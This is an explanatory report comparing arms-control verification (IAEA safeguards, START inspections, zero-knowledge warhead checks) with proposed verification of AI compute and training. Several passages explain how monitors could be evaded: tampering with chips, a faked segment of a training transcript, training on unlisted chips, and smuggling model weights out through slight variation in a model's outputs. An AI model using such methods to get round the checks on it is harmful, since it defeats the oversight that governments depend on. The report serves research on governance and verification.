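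A state with an Additional Protocol has to declare much more, including uranium mines, centrifuge factories and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and, with some exceptions, take samples anywhere in the country. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) notes that the IAEA can then reach a "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Reaching that conclusion can take years. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements had undeclared material or activities.

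Inspectors with the right to go almost anywhere still need to know where to look. An opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Israel bombed a building in Syria several years before the IAEA concluded that it had "very likely" been a reactor. Baker thinks tips from national intelligence agencies are irreplaceable for finding suspect sites. Intelligence agencies need inspectors too, because other governments have little reason to believe a rival's spies. IAEA inspectors took samples at three sites in Iran after receiving tips about at least some of them, and found particles of processed uranium at all three. Iran struggled to explain the particles.

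Baker knows of no major failure where a state had both agreements in force. However, almost no state is known to have pursued a nuclear weapon under both, so this record is weak evidence of how well the system would detect a state determined to cheat.

### Gates, quotas and satellites

The Soviet Union rejected inspections in its first arms treaties with the United States because it feared espionage. The two sides relied instead on *national technical means*, the satellites, radars and other instruments a state can use to watch another from outside. They accepted inspectors in the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and later in START I, which limited long-range nuclear weapons.

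Under START I, each side's inspectors also watched the gates of a few of the other's missile factories. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how they stayed around the clock and checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold a missile or other item the treaty limited. They didn't have to enter the factory, so they could check what left it without learning how it made missiles. The proposal to hash all traffic at the edge of a data centre follows the same logic.

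New START, which took effect in 2011, dropped the gate monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid the warheads' design. Under all three treaties, inspectors mainly visited declared sites, and each side depended on its satellites and spies to find anything hidden.

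Satellites don't need the other side's permission, but the treaties made them much more useful. The parties agreed not to jam them or put nets over mobile missiles, and sometimes had to open roofs so that satellites could see underneath. START I also banned most encryption of data from missile tests. Other distant sensors work with even less help from the state being monitored. An international network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests from sound waves and airborne particles.

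The only allegation of serious secret cheating under these three treaties came 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, when the United States accused Russia of developing and testing a banned missile. Baker tentatively credits the detection to American monitoring, especially national technical means, although it's unclear how promptly the Americans noticed. Detection didn't save the treaty, and the United States withdrew.

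New START ended without a proven breach of its limits. The United States and Russia paused inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia then refused to resume them. It suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would stay within the limits on warheads, but Wasil and colleagues point out that the lack of inspections made compliance harder to confirm. The treaty expired in February 2026.

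### Iran and the missing uranium

Under a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran accepted extra cameras and instruments at its nuclear sites. It stopped honouring those commitments in February 2021 but let the equipment keep running, and the recordings stayed under seal in Iran. The IAEA hoped to use them to reconstruct events if Iran returned to the deal. IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes how this plan failed. An incident at a centrifuge workshop in June 2021 damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data. A year later, Iran told the agency that it would remove all 27 cameras not required by its basic safeguards agreement. The IAEA thought it could make up for a gap in monitoring of three to four weeks at most. AP's *UN nuclear watchdog* (2022) reported that "40-something" other cameras would stay.

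The cameras and seals worked for as long as Iran allowed them. Their removal was obvious, but because of it the IAEA could not say with full confidence how many centrifuges Iran had made since February 2021.

Inspectors still had regular access to Iran's declared facilities. According to *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025), they carried out hundreds of inspections a year, which took more than 1,000 person-days. On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA signed a new agreement on inspections in Cairo in September, but Iran ended it in November.

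Iran had about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. The stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of that isotope as enough for one weapon, so Iran had enough for about ten if it enriched the uranium further. The IAEA can no longer say where the material is. In February 2026, satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

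The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of February. In June, inspectors visited the Bushehr power station, and the IAEA's board demanded the rest of the access that Iran owed. Three months later, four Western powers complained in a joint statement that Iran had disregarded the demand (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). By November, nothing had changed. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Bushehr was the only place inspected in the previous quarter. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is.

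Iran told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". That was a reasonable argument in the summer of 2025, when inspectors left because of the bombing, not on Iran's orders. It is weaker a year and a half later. The four Western powers, one of which took part in the bombing, say the IAEA's head has repeatedly stated that no technical obstacle remains.

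### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. They make routine visits, and any member state can also request a *challenge inspection* of a suspect site in another member state. Inspectors in Iraq lacked this power, but no state has ever used it. A government that requested one might have to reveal what its spies knew, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing.

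The unused power may still deter some cheating, because other states would be most likely to make a request when they already had good evidence. But a state that doubts anyone will make a request has little to fear from it. The organisation also sends fact-finding missions to investigate alleged violations. Syria lost some of its rights under the convention because it used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections.

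The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which defectors later revealed. Inspectors might not have found the programme, since much of the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, but they would have made it riskier to run. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a later verification proposal because it might expose proprietary information. AI developers now give the same reason for limiting outside access.

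### Counting chips and copying weights

Baker calls the lesson for AI "qualified optimism". The argument covers only the training of models on thousands of specialised chips, with mechanisms in the chips that report what they do. For each likely obstacle, Baker looks for a nuclear agreement that overcame a similar or greater one:

- **Secrecy.** States let inspectors and cameras near secret centrifuge designs, and the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were.
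- **Cost.** By Baker's rough calculations, inspections of data centres would cost less than nuclear safeguards or about the same. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022.
- **Lack of precedent.** The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones.

The optimism depends on researchers developing affordable and secure ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and on governments setting up a first, incomplete inspection system that they can quickly strengthen.

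In one respect, AI chips are easier to track than Iran's uranium. Rauf calculates that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% would fit in as few as 16 cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 centimetres wide. A hundred thousand AI chips fill a large building and need a great deal of power and cooling. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could compare those companies' sales records with what they found in the data centres.

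Records of chip time could reveal a discrepancy, as North Korea's nuclear waste did. Ten thousand chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If a developer's declared work accounts for only 5 million, inspectors can ask what happened to the other 2.2 million. The developer could answer that the chips were idle or that its software was inefficient, so the gap would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove cheating.

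Methods from weapons treaties could let inspectors confirm how many chips a state had, but not how many copies of a dangerous model. Uranium accounting works because removing uranium from a store reduces the amount left. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so no count changes. The guards at a missile factory's gate could ignore any box too small to hold a missile, but a model's weights fit on a few portable drives.

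Speed is also a problem. The IAEA times its inspections by how long it would take to turn nuclear material into a weapon, which is at least a few weeks for most material. Critics say modern centrifuges have made even that schedule too slow. A data centre can switch from serving customers to training a forbidden model as soon as somebody loads different software, and switch back before inspectors arrive, so by the IAEA's logic it would need constant monitoring.

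Baker proposes a tamper-evident log on the chip that inspectors could read afterwards. This is sensible in principle, but two years later Chuang and colleagues demonstrated attacks that let a machine's owner defeat the protections then on sale. Equipment that both sides have helped to design might do better, but the first of Baker's two preparations is still far from complete.

The number of chips that inspectors must look for will also change, because better algorithms keep reducing how many are needed to train a model of a given ability. Plutonium is different, since physics sets the minimum amount needed for a bomb. Baker accepts that algorithms and data are harder to track than chips, and that ordinary commercial chips could become a loophole. If dangerous training eventually fits in a few server racks, inspectors will face a problem closer to that of biological weapons, where small illicit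 sites look just like legitimate ones.

The nuclear record may also overstate how well inspection would work for AI, because most IAEA safeguards apply to states that have given up nuclear weapons, many of which never badly wanted any. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, would have to accept checks on a technology in which they are competing. The closest precedents are therefore the treaties between Washington and Moscow, and New START's inspections stopped when relations broke down. In 2023, Baker also expected states to accept only less burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a lower priority. They may be willing to accept more now.

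Inspections of large data centres can still be useful, and Baker's second preparation doesn't have to wait for better chips. The IAEA started with research reactors, extended its checks to all declared facilities, and began looking seriously for hidden ones only after Iraq. Agreeing on the Additional Protocol then took six years, and some states still haven't accepted it. The changes that the agency could make under its existing powers came much faster, which is a good reason to write broad powers into the first AI agreement, even if inspectors can't yet use them all.

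## Instruments that both sides can trust

New START's inspectors could count warheads under a cover because anything on top of a deployed missile was almost certainly a warhead. That method would not be enough for a treaty that required states to dismantle warheads, because a state could send a dummy to the dismantlement hall in a sealed container and keep the real weapon. Inspectors could tell the difference by measuring the radiation from the container, but a detailed measurement would also reveal how the weapon works.

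Checking how a developer trained an AI model raises the same difficulty, because the code, data and weights that would settle the question are what the developer most wants to keep secret. Nuclear scientists have worked on their version of this problem since the 1990s, and several of their solutions also apply to AI.

### One detector, two suspicious parties

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston describe two checks that any instrument must pass. In *certification*, the host, who owns the warhead, satisfies itself that the instrument can't leak secrets. In *authentication*, the inspector makes sure that the instrument works as designed and displays genuine measurements. Inspectors have to repeat authentication at every visit, because the instrument probably stays with the host in between.

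The usual compromise is an *information barrier*. The detector takes a full measurement, a sealed computer compares it with agreed criteria, and the inspector sees only a green or a red light. According to Physics World, however, the inspector could still steal the secret data, or the owner could rig the device so that harmless objects pass as warheads.

Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on such measurements from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. According to Glaser and colleagues, the initiative's approach confirmed only that an object contained at least a minimum mass of plutonium and that its mix of isotopes was within limits. This protects the design well, but a host who knows the thresholds also knows what it could substitute.

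Britain and Norway began building an information barrier together in 2007. Their device measures gamma rays and reports whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes is above an agreed threshold. Their 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, describes tests on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and on standard samples in 2014. The device could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the partners were still working out how to interpret a result when nobody could tell the inspectors what was in the container.

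In a 2010 exercise, Norwegian inspectors visited a British site that stood in for a weapons complex. The hosts wouldn't hand over building plans or explain how the containers were made, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether the hosts could fool the detector. They left with an incomplete understanding of the facility. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a similar disagreement in an exercise between the United States and Britain. The monitors hadn't expected to justify their authentication work, but the hosts had expected an equal say in it.

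### Measuring without recording the secret

Glaser and colleagues wanted an instrument that never holds the secret and so can't leak it. In their example, Alice has two small bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and pours an equal, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts those buckets too. If the two totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't work out what that number was. If Alice cheats by making one pair unequal, Bob has only a one in ten chance of leaving that pair uncounted.

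The proposal for warheads uses neutrons instead of marbles and was published as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A neutron beam is aimed at the object, and detectors behind it count how many neutrons get through. Suppose a genuine warhead would let 3,200 neutrons reach a particular detector. The host secretly preloads that detector with 1,800 counts to bring the total to 5,000, and preloads every other detector to reach the same total. A genuine warhead then produces 5,000 everywhere, which reveals nothing about its shape. If someone has removed plutonium, more neutrons get through and some totals exceed 5,000. In the earlier paper's simulations, the method detected the removal of 800 grams.

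A dishonest host could preload the detectors so that a dummy would pass as a warhead. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the test object and which on a reference warhead. A cheating host would guess the assignment wrong half the time. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

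The method shows only that two objects match, so two identical dummies would pass. The inspectors need another reason to believe that the reference warhead is real, such as having picked it themselves from a deployed missile.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated the comparison with detectors that contain no electronics, which removes many of the places where either party could hide a way to cheat. AI verification can't avoid electronics, because its evidence consists of digital records that only a computer can check.

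### Opening five units out of twenty

An inspector can take apart an instrument that contains electronics, but neither party may want to use it afterwards. The host would suspect that the inspector had added something. Opening it after a measurement is also a problem for the host, because the instrument may still hold secrets.

Random selection avoids both problems. The host supplies many identical units, and the inspector randomly chooses some to take apart and others to use. In the 2010 exercise, the host supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection, according to slides by the UK government (2012).

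Suppose the host delivers 20 units, has doctored 5 of them, and the inspector opens 5. The chance that all five opened units are clean is

(15/20) × (14/19) × (13/18) × (12/17) × (11/16) ≈ 19%,

so the inspector has about an 81% chance of finding a doctored one. If the host had doctored only one unit, the chance would be just 25%.

Doctoring a unit helps the host only if the inspector then uses it. If the inspector needs only one working unit, a single doctored unit has a 1 in 20 chance of being the one in use. The host does best by doctoring three, but that still gets a doctored unit into use undetected only about 8% of the time. The odds are much worse for the inspector if all 15 remaining units go into service, as they might in a data centre, and one bad unit is enough to hide a violation.

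Opening units also works only if the inspector can recognise a doctored one. If all 20 units share a flaw that the inspector can't see, opening every one of them won't help. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance about a chip's design and manufacture against a highly capable adversary.

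### Re-running part of a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed combining random selection with a kind of information barrier to check how a developer trained its models. Each chip would save a snapshot of its share of the model's weights at random moments and store the hash. The developer would keep a *training transcript* containing the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals. For each hash inspectors found on a chip, the developer would have to produce a transcript that accounted for it.

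Repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier picks random segments, each running from one saved copy of the weights to the next. It loads the earlier copy, trains it on the recorded data and compares the result with the later copy. Small hardware variations prevent an exact match, so the verifier accepts any difference below a set limit.

The arithmetic is the same as for random proofs of a provider's replies. If a share f of the segments is false, n random checks include at least one false segment with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks again give a probability of about 95%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/f checks, so if only 0.1% of the segments were false, it would take about 3,000.

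Checking random segments works well against a developer that used forbidden data for a noticeable part of the run, but badly against one that needs only a single false segment, for example to jump from a compliant training history to weights that came from somewhere else. If the transcript had 10,000 segments, 300 random checks would have a 3% chance of including the false one. Verifiers could also check the segments in which the weights changed most, but researchers have found ways to fool earlier versions of such tests. Shavit leaves a provably secure method as an open problem. The developer must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests to expect, which gives the verifier an advantage.

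To protect the developer's secrets, the re-running would take place in a *trusted cluster*, a small group of chips with no outside connection. The developer would first hand over only hashes of the transcript, and later bring the transcript itself into the cluster, which would report only whether the checks succeeded. Baker and colleagues divide the cluster's security between the two sides, much as a host and an inspector would. The verifier supplies and guards the machines so that it can trust the result, and the developer controls what leaves the building.

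The verifier also needs to visit enough chips to find a telltale snapshot. If a forbidden run used a share x of the developer's chips, and each of those holds a snapshot with probability r, then a detection probability of p requires about

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − xr)

inspections. Shavit gives the example of a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations by an owner of 100,000 Nvidia H100s. Spread over a year, it would occupy about 4,000 chips, so x is 4%. With a snapshot every ten days on average and monthly rounds of inspection, r is 95%. A 90% chance of detection then takes about 60 inspections a year. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, would occupy only ten of the chips, and finding it would take about 24,300.

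Shavit expected physical inspections to expose tampering because most attacks on a chip damage it. The later Battering RAM attack can leave no trace, which makes it less certain that inspections would detect tampering.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues don't want to rely on any one of these methods. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle check whether a developer's declarations are accurate and complete. The last column of the table draws on their report and on Scher and Thiergart (2024).

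| Layer | How it could reveal a violation | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Verifier may not trust the supplier, and flawed chips may need replacing | Basic versions on sale, but probably not secure against a state |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | One type might take under two years to design and test |
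| Analog sensors | Power use and other signals don't fit the declared work | Imprecise, and needs a trusted cluster for the analysis | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report it | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Employees give inconsistent answers | People may lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages expose it | Other countries can't easily check the evidence | In use |

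The two reports agree that most of the technical methods need years of work, but they differ on what to do in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access, such as their proposed chip counts, can often replace technology. Baker and colleagues treat inspections for hidden data centres only as a supplement, because a state could build one underground or spread the work over many small sites.

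Scher and Thiergart also favour a simpler device that limits a group of chips instead of monitoring it. The chips in a group of, say, 128 could exchange data freely with each other but would have a very slow connection to the outside. That connection would be fast enough to send text to customers but too slow for the group to contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the hardware but not to any code.

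Multiple layers of verification help because a developer that cheats has to get past all of them. If three independent layers each have a 50% chance of catching a particular violation, together they have an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³). But if all three rely on the same list of chips, a developer can evade them all by training its model on unlisted chips, and a fourth layer that uses the list won't help. A whistleblower programme with a 50% chance of success would help much more, because the people who built or ran a secret data centre would know about it even if its chips were unlisted.

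Other shared weaknesses are less obvious. Network taps and analog sensors may both send their data to the same trusted cluster, and anyone who compromised that cluster could falsify both results. The three layers that depend on people could also weaken together because, as Baker and colleagues point out, fewer employees will know what a company is doing as AI takes over more of the engineering.

### Whistleblowers as a verification method

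A large AI project is hard to keep secret because so many people work on it. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed in the developers' own papers and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If 200 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87%. If the developer can restrict the secret to 20 people, that chance falls to 18%, and probably lower if it picks the most loyal people.

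An anonymous hotline isn't enough against a state that can watch its engineers and tamper with their computers. Baker and colleagues propose that the developer regularly send its relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so nobody could tell who had reported something.

The employees would also need to know what the developer had declared. An engineer may not know that a training run broke a treaty, but could notice that the declaration describes the run wrongly. In the proposal, employees use a computer in the verifier's building to read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work. Representatives of both parties are present but can't see the screen. This keeps the developer's secrets from the verifier and the employee's response from the developer. The arrangement would protect employees far better than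 the terms of OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research.

Rewards could also encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The American securities regulator paid whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. Because rewards could also encourage false accusations, Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the report. Rewards don't guarantee that anyone will come forward, but they require no new hardware.

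### A gateway with no shared processor

The technical layers have advanced on paper. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) explains how a gateway at the edge of a data centre could satisfy both parties without a chip that both must trust.

The developer could try to smuggle information past the gateway in unused parts of each data packet or in the timing of packets. The gateway therefore overwrites the unused parts with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Whoever chose the random numbers could hide a message in them, so the two parties choose them together. Each party commits to a number before either reveals theirs, and the device then combines the two numbers.

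The gateway sends the verifier only hashes of the traffic, through an optical fibre. A passive splitter divides the light so the developer gets an identical copy and can confirm that nothing else is leaving. The verifier uses splitters in the same way to check the developer's parts of the device. Each party relies on its own computers and on the physics of the splitter.

Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated the gateway. Their software ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, although they note that other researchers' devices have cleaned traffic at the higher speed. They also found that a large leak remains, because a model's answers vary slightly for innocent reasons and a developer could use that variation to encode about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could send out 40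 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the model's output exactly reproducible would stop most of this leak.

Researchers are also studying the sensor layer, for example in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). By contrast, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no prototype of a system that would require several parties to approve a training run before it starts.

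### What could go wrong

Even a good monitor on every declared chip would reveal nothing about undeclared chips. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them all. Some monitored sites would also need exemptions, because the same chips run climate models and other non-AI work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) limits its analysis to specialised AI chips and leaves open whether anyone could use gaming cards or ordinary processors to break an agreement.

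Monitors could also become tools for spying or sabotage. An intelligence agency would like to have a network tap in a rival's data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, openly published design, and that the host scan the devices and take a random sample apart. This is the warhead inspectors' method with the roles reversed. Because there is a limit to what anyone can see inside a chip, the host would also want a physical restriction on how much data each device can send.

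Some monitoring proposals would also create the power to shut AI chips down. The chips would stop working unless they regularly received a licence confirming that their owner was complying with the treaty. Whoever issued the licences could cripple another country's AI industry in an unrelated dispute. Requiring several parties to agree before a shutdown would reduce this risk, but somebody still has to build the system for that. Baker and colleagues describe a milder alternative in which chips designated by the owner issue the licences and the verifier can only watch. The verifier would notice undeclared chips requesting a licence but couldn't switch anything off. This seems better for most treaties, because a state is more likely to accept a device that can only report on it.

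Governments could also abuse the methods that rely on people. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them, because a repressive state could use them on anyone.

Finally, the technical layers may not be ready when governments want them. Replacing poorly secured chips would be extremely expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. The expense favours separate devices that inspectors can add to existing data centres, but funders had put little money into these by 2025. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of such devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers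 for a few months, so a government could test fairly cheaply whether the design survives a determined attack.
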